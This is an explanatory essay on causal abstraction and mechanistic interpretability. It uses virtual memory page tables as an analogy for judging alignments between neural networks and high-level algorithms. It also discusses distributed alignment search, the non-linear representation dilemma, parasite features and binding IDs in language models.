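The argument for the three-page model assumed that no two pages share a frame. MIT's lecture notes treat separate frames as the normal situation, but operating systems sometimes share frames deliberately. Suppose the table is 2, 0, 0, so pages 1 and 2 are both in frame 0 and the program reads 30, 10, 10. If it writes 99 to page 1, it then reads 30, 99, 99, while the high-level model predicts 30, 99, 10, which no write to a page can produce. The translated description also omits the contents of frame 1, since no page maps to it.

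How much this matters depends on whether the programs write to the shared frame. Course notes from the University of Virginia explain that several programs can use a single copy of a library, a collection of ready-made code. If none of them can write to it, each program reads the same instructions it would read from its own copy, so the model with separate pages predicts correctly. Programs can also share a frame to send each other data. A write by one program is then supposed to change what another reads, so the high-level model needs either a single variable for the shared page or a mechanism that changes both pages together. The shared frame may have a different page number in each program.

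Pages on disk require a smaller change. When the operating system moves a page out of memory, it marks the table entry as unmapped and records the page's disk location in the rest of the entry. We can therefore let $p(v)$ be any location, in memory or on disk, and keep the same rule for $w$. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a program writes to page 6, which is on disk. The operating system saves page 14 from frame 5 to disk, loads page 6 into that frame, updates the table and runs the instruction again. Both pages have moved, but only the program's write has changed its data.

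While page 6 is in memory, the disk may still have an older copy of it. The table entry identifies the current copy, just as the highest sequence number does for the stored value with several copies. Some pages have no location, because operating systems often don't set up a page until the program first uses it. The alignment then has to assign such a page the contents it will have on first use.

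To save time, processors keep recent translations in a small, fast store called the translation lookaside buffer, so the hardware does not always use the table in memory. Suppose the operating system swaps pages 0 and 1 together with their contents, but the buffer still lists frame 0 for page 1. The program will then read 30 from page 1 instead of 10. So $p$ must stand for the translation that the hardware will use on the next access. When the processor switches to another program, which has its own table, the operating system changes the register that points to the current table and marks the old program's translations in the buffer as invalid.

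### Access times and damage to neighbouring rows

The programmer's model predicts what a program will read from a page, but not how long the read will take. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, reaching a disk takes about 100,000 times as long as reaching main memory. If one read in a million goes to the disk, the average read takes about 1.1 times as long as one from memory. If one in a thousand does, the average read takes about 101 times as long. If reading time is a high-level variable, the mechanism from "read page 1" to reading time depends on the workload, even though the program gets the same number each time.

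Adding a variable for whether the page is in memory makes this mechanism much more stable, but then the programmer has to track something virtual memory was meant to hide. The model can safely leave out time only if nothing the program does depends on it. A program that gives up on a calculation after one second may write different results on a busy computer, so a model of page contents alone is incomplete for that program.

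The University of Virginia notes explain that the page table stops a program from reading another's memory directly, but that a program can still learn something about what other programs have accessed by timing its own memory accesses. Engineers had relied on the page table to separate programs for decades before they recognised how much information this timing could leak.

Physical damage to data is harder to accommodate. In some memory chips, accessing one row of cells many times quickly can flip bits in the neighbouring rows, a fault called Rowhammer. Suppose each frame in the three-page computer is one row, with frame 1 between frames 0 and 2. Under the original table, page 1 is in frame 0 and page 2 is next to it in frame 1, so a program that reads page 1 too often may corrupt page 2. If the operating system swaps pages 0 and 2, together with their contents, page 1 stays where it is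 but is now next to page 0, so the same reads may corrupt page 0 instead.

In the high-level model, reading one page never changes another, and no choice of alignment will make that true here. The frames are no longer interchangeable, because it matters which ones are adjacent. A model that included the table and the positions of the rows could predict which page is at risk. In a model with only pages, the mechanism by which reading page 1 affects page 2 depends on the distribution, because the effect varies with how often the workload places them side by side.

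## Two inputs that always agree: an alignment that holds only on the observed inputs

The engineer who concluded that page 1 was frame 0 saw her rule fail in a few runs, even on a quiet computer. An alignment can also be wrong without ever failing, if the inputs never take the combination of values that would reveal the mistake. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute, and some use causal abstraction to check their explanations.

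### A chain that starts from the wrong input

The low-level model is a circuit with five variables, each 0 or 1:

$$X_3 := X_1, \qquad X_4 := X_2, \qquad X_5 := X_3.$$

The output is $X_5$, so $X_1$ determines it. $X_2$ has no effect on the output, because $X_4$ copies it and nothing uses $X_4$. The only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The high-level model is a chain of three variables, with $Y_2 := Y_1$ and $Y_3 := Y_2$. It describes the circuit well if $Y_1$ stands for $X_1$, $Y_2$ for $X_3$ and $Y_3$ for $X_5$. But the post lets $Y_1$ stand for the idle input:

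$$\tau(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, x_5) = (x_2, x_3, x_5).$$

Someone who read the chain with this alignment would think that $X_2$ causes the output.

The post's consistency test requires every hard intervention on $Y_2$ to have a counterpart in the circuit that gives the same result after translation. Setting $Y_2$ to a value corresponds to setting $X_3$ to the same value. For each of the two inputs, we can set $Y_2$ to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, which gives six cases to check.

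| Input | Intervention | Circuit, $X_1$ to $X_5$ | Translated | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | Set to 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

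The last two columns agree in every row, so the chain passes. On the input (1, 0), however, the circuit's variables become 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which transl

ate to 0, 1, 1. The chain starts from $Y_1 = 0$ and predicts 0, 0, 0, so it gets the output wrong. It also fails on (0, 1), where it predicts an output of 1 and the circuit gives 0.

### The link that no intervention tests

The chain has two links. The link from $Y_2$ to $Y_3$ is correct because $X_5$ copies $X_3$, and the interventions on $X_3$ test this. The link from $Y_1$ to $Y_2$ is wrong, but those interventions don't test it, because setting $X_3$ by hand overrides whatever normally determines it. The only evidence for this link is that $X_2$ and $X_3$ were equal when nobody intervened, and that equality can fail under intervention, just as a barometer stops predicting storms if someone moves its needle.

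Researchers who study networks often use interchange interventions, which set an internal variable to the value it would have taken on a different input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* explains that in practice one may be able to check an abstraction only on values that the low-level model produces, and it defines a weaker relation, interchange abstraction, for this situation. Geiger and colleagues define an alignment's interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the two models behave alike.

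This score does not reveal the idle input either. Suppose we run the circuit on one input but set $X_3$ to the value it takes on a second input. The circuit then outputs the second input's $X_1$, while the chain, under the same change, outputs the second input's $X_2$. The outputs match exactly when these two values are equal, so the accuracy is the share of inputs with $X_1 = X_2$. It is 100% when only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. If the values agree in 99% of inputs, the accuracy is 99%, which would look like strong evidence that $X_2$ is a cause, even though it has no effect in the circuit.

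An idle part of a network can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron with no outgoing connections that an alignment can still use to pass such tests.

### Does the alignment single out an input?

One could object that the post's alignment doesn't pick out $X_2$. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the rules "read $X_1$" and "read $X_2$" return the same number, so they are the same function on these inputs. A footnote in the post allows readers to treat the two inputs as a single variable with two values. The chain then represents only that the pair determines the output, which is true, and the mistake comes from labeling $Y_1$ as $X_2$.

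The objection is mathematically correct, but it implies that passing the test doesn't show which input matters. To find out, a researcher has to treat $X_1$ and $X_2$ as separate variables and include interventions on $X_2$ alone. If both inputs are 0 and she sets $X_2$ to 1, the chain predicts that the output will change to 1. The output actually stays at 0, so the alignment fails.

The post's author thinks Geiger and colleagues' formal definition of abstraction has the same weakness. That seems right if the inputs form one variable with two values, because an alignment then has to cover only those two values. It seems wrong if the definition allows interventions that set each input separately.

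### Two replies

One commenter on the post replies that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. If an abstraction holds on a given set of inputs, one can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on that set but breaks the abstraction on a new input. The author restates this with numbered inputs. The new model gives the same outputs as the original for inputs 1 to $n$, but its output for input $n+1$ does not translate to the high-level prediction.

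Even the correct alignment, in which $Y_1$ stands for $X_1$, can break in this way. Suppose $X_1$ can also be 2, and a circuit copies 0 and 1 to the output but turns 2 into 0. No test on the inputs 0 and 1 would distinguish this circuit from the original, but the chain fails when the input is 2.

The author agrees, finds the result unsurprising, and adds that people who work on interpretability should think more about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) similarly points out that its theorem about the existence of alignments does not guarantee that they will work on unseen inputs.) But the author mainly objects that an abstraction can misrepresent the mechanism of the model being studied. The commenter needs a different circuit to break the correct alignment, whereas the alignment with $X_2$ is already wrong about the original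 circuit. Anyone with the wiring diagram can see, without trying a new input, that no path leads from $X_2$ to the output.

A second commenter asks whether the complaint is that the explanation is poor even on the two permitted inputs, and that its failure on (1, 0) is evidence of this. This commenter is willing to accept explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on almost all inputs but fail on examples that are easy to construct. Such an explanation should state the condition under which it holds, which here is $X_1 = X_2$.

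The author accepts this account of the complaint but not the remedy. Adding the condition makes the chain's predictions correct, but the chain is still not a good explanation of how the circuit produces its output, even when the condition holds.

Some conditions mark a real limit of a mechanism. An adding machine with three digits gives correct sums up to 999. Within that range, "it adds the two numbers" is a good explanation, and increasing one number by 5 raises the total by 5, as the explanation implies. The condition $X_1 = X_2$ is different, because changing $X_2$ alone has no effect on the output, even if the inputs agreed beforehand. The chain that starts from $X_1$ makes the same predictions on the two permitted inputs and doesn't need the condition. Stating a condition is better than leaving it out, but the condition may keep readers from noticing that an arrow in the model is wrong.

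### Implementation without a good explanation

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues distinguish whether a system implements an algorithm from whether saying so explains much. If we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, they find it hard to imagine what we could demand beyond a causal abstraction of the kind they define. But they think we are almost never in that position, because we usually see a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do on other inputs or after further training.

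They give the example of a child who solves the same task as their XNOR circuit, with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces as inputs. We might credit the child with a general skill at comparing pairs. If the child then failed with arrows pointing up and down, we would conclude that the original test had not measured that skill.

On this view, one could accept that the circuit implements the chain on the two permitted inputs and still call the chain a poor explanation, because it fails on the first new input. The post's author thinks the chain is already wrong on the two permitted inputs. No experiment restricted to those inputs can settle this disagreement, since changing $X_2$ alone produces an input outside the set. But if "$X_2$ causes the output" means that changing $X_2$ could change the output, the author is right, because that statement is false of this circuit even if no one ever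 changes $X_2$ alone.

### Changing how the inputs occur together

The principle of independent mechanisms suggests testing an alignment by changing the joint distribution of the inputs, without changing the circuit, and checking whether the high-level mechanisms stay the same. The table shows how often $Y_2$ is 1 when $Y_1$ is 1, if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 1 half the time and agree with probability $a$.

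| Probability that the inputs agree | $Y_1$ stands for $X_2$ | $Y_1$ stands for $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

When $a$ is 0.5, the inputs are independent, so the idle input does not help predict $Y_2$. When $a$ is 0, $Y_2$ is always the opposite of $Y_1$. $X_3$ still copies $X_1$ in every run, so the mechanism for $Y_2$ appears to change with the distribution only because the alignment is wrong.

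Changing the distribution doesn't always reveal that the alignment holds only on the observed inputs. If (0, 0) becomes nine times as common as (1, 1), $X_2$ still equals $X_3$ in every run, and the alignment still passes. Beckers and Halpern require a match for every distribution, but that doesn't help if the only distributions considered are over the two permitted inputs. The experimenter has to produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), and to think of doing so, must suspect that the alignment has been using one input in place of the other.

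The page-table alignment still holds when the workload changes because it looks up the current frame in the table, which is part of the computer's state. A similar rule for the circuit would have to read $X_2$ when the inputs agree and reverse it when they differ, which amounts to reading $X_1$. Even the engineer's crude rule was better than the alignment with $X_2$ in one respect, because writing to frame 0 changed the program's data whenever page 1 was in that frame, whereas setting $X_2$ never changes the circuit's output.

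### When nobody can vary the inputs

Suppose the circuit is sealed and a single switch sets both inputs, so a researcher can't inspect the wiring or vary the inputs separately. Four rules fit everything she can observe: copy $X_1$, copy $X_2$, output 1 only if both inputs are 1, and output 1 if at least one input is 1. These rules differ only on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the switch never produces, so neither more runs nor interventions on $X_3$ will help her choose between them. She can still predict the effect of the switch, but she can't tell whether either input is idle, or which one.

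Even a new distribution may not settle the matter if she can't be sure that the circuit stayed the same. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) give an example in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* with a cause $X$ and an effect $Y$. At first $X$ is always 0, and $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.4. After some action, $X$ is always 1, and $Y$ is 1 with probability 0.6. We can't determine from the data whether the action changed the mechanism for $Y$, because no value of $X$ occurs both before and after the action.

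The same difficulty arises if the circuit's inputs switch from always agreeing to always disagreeing. An output of 1 on (1, 0) fits both a circuit that has always copied $X_1$ and one that copied $X_2$ until the inputs changed and has copied $X_1$ since. The researcher can check whether a computer program's code is the same as before, but when she studies people, she has to consider that they may respond differently once they notice that two prices no longer move together.

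Someone could still defend the alignment with $X_2$ by explaining away its failure on (1, 0). They could say that whoever fed in (1, 0) also accidentally intervened on $Y_2$ and set it to 1. The translated result was 0, 1, 1, which is exactly what the chain predicts for an input of 0 under that intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this kind of reasoning makes causal models impossible to refute. If we decide which intervention an action carried out by checking whether the results match the model's predictions for that intervention, no experiment can count against any model that fits the original observations. They regard neural networks as an unusual case where researchers can avoid this problem. A network is built as a causal model, its connections give the graph, and what counts as an intervention on a neuron seems unambiguous. Likewise, the defence fails for the open circuit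 because anyone can check that nobody set $X_3$ by hand. For a sealed system, the researcher has to decide before the experiment which actions count as changing only the inputs.

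## Neural networks: alignments fitted to a sample of inputs

Researchers who have a neural network's weights can inspect it far more closely than a sealed circuit, but its parts aren't labeled with what they represent. If researchers suspect that a network compares the shapes within each of two pairs, they still have to find where it stores the result of each comparison, if it stores them at all. They usually do this by fitting an alignment between the network and a high-level algorithm on a sample of inputs. A good fit may show how the network works, or it may only reflect the sample and the flexibility of the alignment.

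### Rotating a layer before swapping its values

In the hand-made network for the XNOR circuit, each of the two middle gates had its own pair of units. Training seldom produces such a clean separation. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues report that a search for separate groups of units failed in a network trained on the same kind of task, but that rotating a layer's activations (the numbers its units produce) was enough to reveal the two gates. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the method for learning such a rotation.

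One of their examples is a network that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

$$H_1 = 0.94\,X_1 - 0.34\,X_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34\,X_1 + 0.94\,X_2,$$

and it answers "true" when $H_1 + H_2$ is greater than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that $H_1$ stores the first input. She runs the network on (0, 1), which gives $H_1 = -0.34$ and $H_2 = 0.94$, and then replaces $H_1$ with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1). If she were right, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1. But the sum is only 1.54, so the answer is still "false".

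The hidden units are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If she rotates them back, she gets two coordinates, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, which equal $X_1$ and $X_2$. She can swap $Y_1$ instead, which changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), and then undo her rotation. The hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true". Like the translation from frames to pages, the rotation changes only the variables she uses to describe the system.

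### Hierarchical equality, step by step

She could calculate that rotation from the weights. In larger networks, distributed alignment search has to learn it from examples. In the hierarchical equality task, a network has to give the XNOR circuit's answer for two pairs of objects. The hypothesis is that it does so by carrying out the circuit, with $B_1$ and $B_2$ recording whether each pair matches. In the version of the task in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, each object is a list of four numbers and the network has three layers of sixteen units. The search goes like this:

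1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of its rotated coordinates will stand for each variable, say eight for $B_1$ and eight for $B_2$. Start with a random rotation.
2. Pick a base input and a source input. Suppose both pairs match in the base, while only the second pair matches in the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the coordinates for $B_1$ from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
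4. Make the same change in the circuit. $B_1$ becomes 0 and $B_2$ stays at 1, so the circuit outputs 0.
5. If the network gives a different answer, adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error, but leave the network's own weights alone.

The researchers used about 1.3 million such interventions, a third each on $B_1$, on $B_2$ and on both. They then measured the rotation's interchange intervention accuracy on 10,000 new ones.

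In the original experiments, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with 100% accuracy for hierarchical equality. They did the same for a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence implies another, where the sentences differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The high-level variable was whether the first word implies the second. But the coordinates for this variable split into one part for each word, so they stored the two words rather than the relation between them. In the equality network, the coordinates did not split into parts for the individual objects. A perfect score is therefore not enough to tell what a set of coordinates represents.

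### More flexible maps fit more algorithms

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* repeats the equality experiment with three kinds of map. The first leaves the activations unchanged, the second rotates them, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can stretch and bend the space of activations as long as the changes can be undone.

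With rotations, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in earlier work, but with reversible networks it was close to perfect in all three layers. A conclusion that the network compares the pairs early on and then discards the results would therefore depend on the choice of map.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each record whether one of three pairs matches. "$A$ and $B$, or $B$ and $C$" is true exactly when "$B$, and either $A$ or $C$" is true, but the two formulas have different intermediate variables. The researchers trained one network to store the variables of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store those of the second. From that layer on, the right algorithm fitted almost perfectly when the maps were rotations, while the wrong one scored only around 75% in the first network and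 65% in the second. When the maps were reversible networks, these differences almost disappeared, so a researcher using those maps could not have told which algorithm each network had learned.

### Why any algorithm fits any network that solves the task

The paper also proves a general theorem. If a network solves a task, then under certain conditions every algorithm for that task is an abstraction of the network, as long as the alignment may be any reversible map of each layer. The theorem makes five assumptions:

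- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all texts and of all digital images of a given size.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations. The paper proves that this holds with probability 1 for a transformer, the usual design for language models, if its weights are random and one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it.
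- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

A simplified version of the proof shows how little the network contributes. Because different inputs give different activations, an alignment can map the activations for input number $n$ to the list $(n, n, \dots, n)$, so that each coordinate identifies the entire input. To make the first coordinate represent $B_1$, we look up input $n$ and record whether its first pair matches.

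If we take the first coordinate from input 3 and the others from input 1, we get the list $(3, 1, \dots, 1)$. No input produces this list, so we can choose which activations it stands for. Input 3 gives the value of $B_1$ and input 1 gives everything else, so we can work out what the algorithm would answer. By the third assumption, some activations make the rest of the network give that answer, and we let the list stand for those. A continuous range of activations works, and the lists we need are countable, so we can give each list its own activations and keep the map reversible. The full proof repeats this layer by layer and uses the spare units to carry information about earlier variables forward.

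The alignment therefore encodes the algorithm's output for every intervention. In terms of description length, it shares a great deal of information with the algorithm it is supposed to test. By contrast, the rule for finding a page through the page table stays the same whatever program the computer runs.

The proof also depends on restricting interventions to values that some input, perhaps combined with earlier interventions, actually produces. If an experimenter could set a coordinate to any number, there would be too many lists to count and this argument would fail. The theorem's map covers every input, but its entry for one input does not constrain its entry for any other, so a map built this way from a sample would give no information about inputs outside that sample.

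The researchers saw this kind of memorising with a third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which keeps a copy of the first object and does the rest in one step. The reversible network scored over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but never above 55% when there were about 1.3 million, where guessing gives 50%. In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues remark that not even multi-layered reversible networks could learn the required maps. That seems to be true only of this third algorithm, since the maps for the other two scored close to 100% on new interventions.

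### Untrained language models that pass the test

One experiment tests indirect object identification, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a competent language model should continue with "Juana". The high-level algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

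The researchers tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learn the task during training. But when the map was a reversible network, the algorithm fitted models of all four sizes with 100% interchange intervention accuracy even before training, when their weights were random.

They also fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The high score is possible because the test leaves out cases where the source sentence is the same as the base. In those cases, swapping a coordinate changes nothing, so an untrained model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong. The map can steer the model towards the right name only when the two sentences differ. So the algorithm is not strictly an abstraction of the untrained model, which one could show by running the model without intervening.

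The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, even before that point. A rotation came close to a perfect fit only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance. The researchers say that this inclines them to trust linear maps here, but that they can't give a formal reason.

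### Control and explanation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem decades ago. They argued that if any map from physical states to program states counts, then running a program is trivial, because almost any object does it. Many philosophers replied that the map must also respect causal relations and what would happen under other conditions. Geiger and colleagues accept that the theorem is an even stronger triviality argument, because its maps do respect the results of interventions.

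Geiger and colleagues still count such a network as implementing the algorithm. They argue that if causal explanation is about manipulation and control, the theorem's maps supply everything such an explanation needs. The interventions form an intervention algebra, as page writes do, so this control is modular, and it always gives the result that the algorithm predicts. They even suggest that the theorem is good news, because its proof provides, in principle, a method for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm. They compare the theorem to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

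Such a map may not provide a good explanation, because it may not help anyone predict what the network will do with new inputs. Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation requires the algorithm to be present in a form "native to how the system works", so that the network itself sorts new inputs into the algorithm's categories. They expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and between tasks.

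This reply separates control from generalisation too sharply, because in practice someone who wants to control a network will need to do so on inputs she hasn't seen. A map fitted to a sample gives her no control on those inputs unless it generalises. The theorem's complete map would give her that control, but to construct it she would have to work out the algorithm's answer to every possible intervention in advance. She could then ignore the network's internal variables and write in whichever activations produce the answer she wants.

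### New names and new currencies

In the main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but used the same names. When the researchers tested generalisation by using different names in the test sentences, even complex maps no longer fitted the untrained model with 410 million weights. For the trained model, the reversible map still scored 100% and the rotation scored reasonably high.

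The untrained model's weights did not change between the two tests, so its mechanisms were the same for the old names and the new ones. The alignment failed on the new names because it depended on the distribution of inputs, like the rule that page 1 is frame 0. This could not be seen from the high score on familiar names. The trained model's alignment probably reflects something the model learned about the order of the names, since it works for people who were not in the data used to fit it.

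A good alignment should also help to predict when a network will make mistakes. Geiger and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to find causal variables in language models and then tried to predict the models' behavior on unfamiliar versions of a task. In one task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two numbers. The new version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which makes no difference to the comparison. Roughly speaking, the models answered correctly when they applied the algorithm they already used to the new question, and the causal variables helped to show whether they had done so. Other methods of prediction can fail when a task changes in this way.

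This is stronger evidence than a high score on the original questions, because the researchers fitted the alignment before they saw the new ones. An alignment is also useful when it does not fit the new questions. If the variable for "is the price above the lower limit?" is missing when the price is in lira, a researcher has a reason to distrust the model's answer.

### Activations that no input produces

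A swap can also mislead by putting a network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The theorem's proof relies on choosing what the network does in one such state, the list $(3, 1, \dots, 1)$. Real swaps can also create such states, because they combine part of one set of activations with part of another, and there may be no input that produces the combination.

Satchel Grant and colleagues (2025) call the results divergent representations. According to Sutter and colleagues' work on parasite features, Grant's group distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones. Changing a unit that has no effect on the output is harmless. A pernicious change activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not activate, so the experimenter observes a mechanism that the network does not normally use. The hand-made XNOR network gave wrong answers for a similar reason when an experimenter set both units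 of a pair to 1, which no binary input can do.

In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" of this kind, which combines two directions in activation space. Activations differ between inputs along the first direction, but the output does not depend on it. The second direction could change the output, but ordinary inputs do not activate it. When an experimenter swaps activations along a direction between the two, the differences along the first activate the second. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so relying on such a direction doesn't prove that a result is an illusion.

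### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues generalise the illusion. A parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output, and neither direction has to be idle or dormant. For example, a subject's gender does not determine whether its verb is singular or plural in English, but a linear map can make it seem to.

Some invented numbers show how. Let $g$ be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Let $n$ control the verb, which is singular when $n$ is below −0.5 and plural when it is above 0.5. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so $n$ is −1 for each. Now describe the activations by the coordinates

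$$u = g, \qquad v = n - g,$$

and swap $u$ while keeping $v$ fixed.

| | $g$ | $n$ | $u$ | $v$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, "the man" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Source, "the woman" | 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | is |
| Base with $u$ from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

The verb becomes plural, as if gender controlled it. Since $n = u + v$, raising $u$ by 2 while holding $v$ fixed also raises $n$ by 2. The link from gender to number comes from the choice of coordinates and does not exist in the network. Checking for unnatural activations would not reveal the mistake, because $g = 1$ and $n = 1$ are the expected values for "the women".

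Sutter and colleagues prove that a reversible linear map can always do this under fairly ordinary conditions. One direction must separate the two groups of inputs clearly relative to the variation within each group, and another must reliably control the output. Rotations can also do it, but under stricter conditions, because they can't magnify a small difference between the groups into a large change in the output.

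They then looked for parasites in real language models, using maps that rotate a layer and then apply a linear map to two of its coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best such map for the gender task made the intended verb form about 17 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 8 times for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did as well as the more flexible maps, at around 12 times. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations had found parasites in GPT-2 Medium.

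In the gender example, if the base and the source are both "the woman", the swap does nothing and the verb stays singular, although an algorithm in which gender controls number requires a plural. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to leave the verb unchanged in such cases. Scoring those pairs by the algorithm's answer would have shown that the model doesn't follow the algorithm.

#### The carried one

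Addition is a more worrying case because the model does solve the task. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, so a researcher could reasonably expect it to have a variable for whether to carry a one. Changing that variable in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found coordinates that seemed to work.

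Three further checks suggest that this was a parasite. In one, Sutter and colleagues trained new maps that used the same difference between inputs to change the sum by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, although no sensible method of addition would add 7 because of a carry.

They also removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy on ordinary additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. The model evidently relied little on the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

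For the last check, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. The unmodified activations all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The researchers drew the same map for a genuine feature, whether a subject is singular or plural. Activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

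Testing on new words does not reliably expose parasites. In another experiment, the model was given sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and classified their sentiment as positive or not. The map linked this classification to whether the subject was food or entertainment. On nouns and adjectives that the researchers had kept out of the training data, swapping the topic still multiplied the odds of the intended classification over the other by about 37. Both halves of the parasite generalise because the model does distinguish food from entertainment, and a direction for sentiment does affect its answer. The link between them is false, as with the circuit's idle input.

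### Pointers inside a language model

The page table showed that a good alignment can use different locations at different times. A similar problem arises when a language model processes "Ann lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome." To answer where Ben lives, the model has to find the right city among its activations for the earlier words, and the city's location changes if the sentences swap places.

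In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found evidence that in such cases language models add matching marks, which they call binding IDs, to the activations for a person and for that person's attribute. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the marks, the models tended to answer with the other person's attribute. The position of the activations in the text mattered much less.

Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism, which they call a lookback, in a language model that answers questions about what characters in a story believe. The model keeps one copy of a mark next to the stored content as an address, and another copy at a later word as a pointer. Attention, which lets a transformer fetch information from earlier words, then finds the address that matches the pointer and retrieves the content.

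"Ben's city is in the second sentence" is a distribution-dependent alignment, because it is correct only for texts that introduce Ben second. "Ben's city is the one whose mark matches Ben's" is a state-dependent alignment that is correct whether Ben is introduced first or second. It can be tested in the same way as the page table: changing a mark without moving the content should change the answer, and moving the content together with its mark should not.

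These pointers are a good reason to think that networks can have legitimate moving alignments. The evidence is still weaker than for virtual memory, where the hardware uses the table on every access and the argument covers every possible table. A network learns its marks from examples, and the marks might become hard to tell apart in a text with a hundred people. Researchers therefore have to find out what range of texts the pointers work for.

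A pointer also requires a more complicated map than distributed alignment search normally uses. Suppose two places hold contents $m_0$ and $m_1$, and let $p$ be 0 if the pointer selects the first and 1 if it selects the second. The content that the model retrieves is

$$w = (1-p)\,m_0 + p\,m_1.$$

This formula multiplies the pointer by the contents, so no rotation of $p$, $m_0$ and $m_1$ can produce $w$ as one of its coordinates. A rotation may still isolate the pointer and the contents, which a researcher can then combine with an explicit rule. Geiger and colleagues list both studies among those that use linear maps to look for causal variables.

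### Which alignments should count?

Researchers have suggested several ways to exclude unwanted alignments. The table compares four of them on the page table, the flexible map for the untrained language models, and parasite features.

| Requirement | Page table | Map for an untrained model | Parasite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map is linear | Fails | Fails | Pass |
| The map has a short description | Passes | Fails if the limit is strict | Pass |
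| The tests single out one algorithm | Passes if one can vary the table | Fails | Some fail |
| The alignment works on new distributions of inputs | Passes | Fails on new names | Some pass |

Linearity is the most common restriction. It makes the search easier, and in the experiment with names it separated trained from untrained models. But it rejects the page table, which is a clear case of implementation, and accepts parasites. Some small networks also store information in a way that no linear map can recover. Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its place in the list as the vector's length, so two copies of the same symbol lay on the same line.

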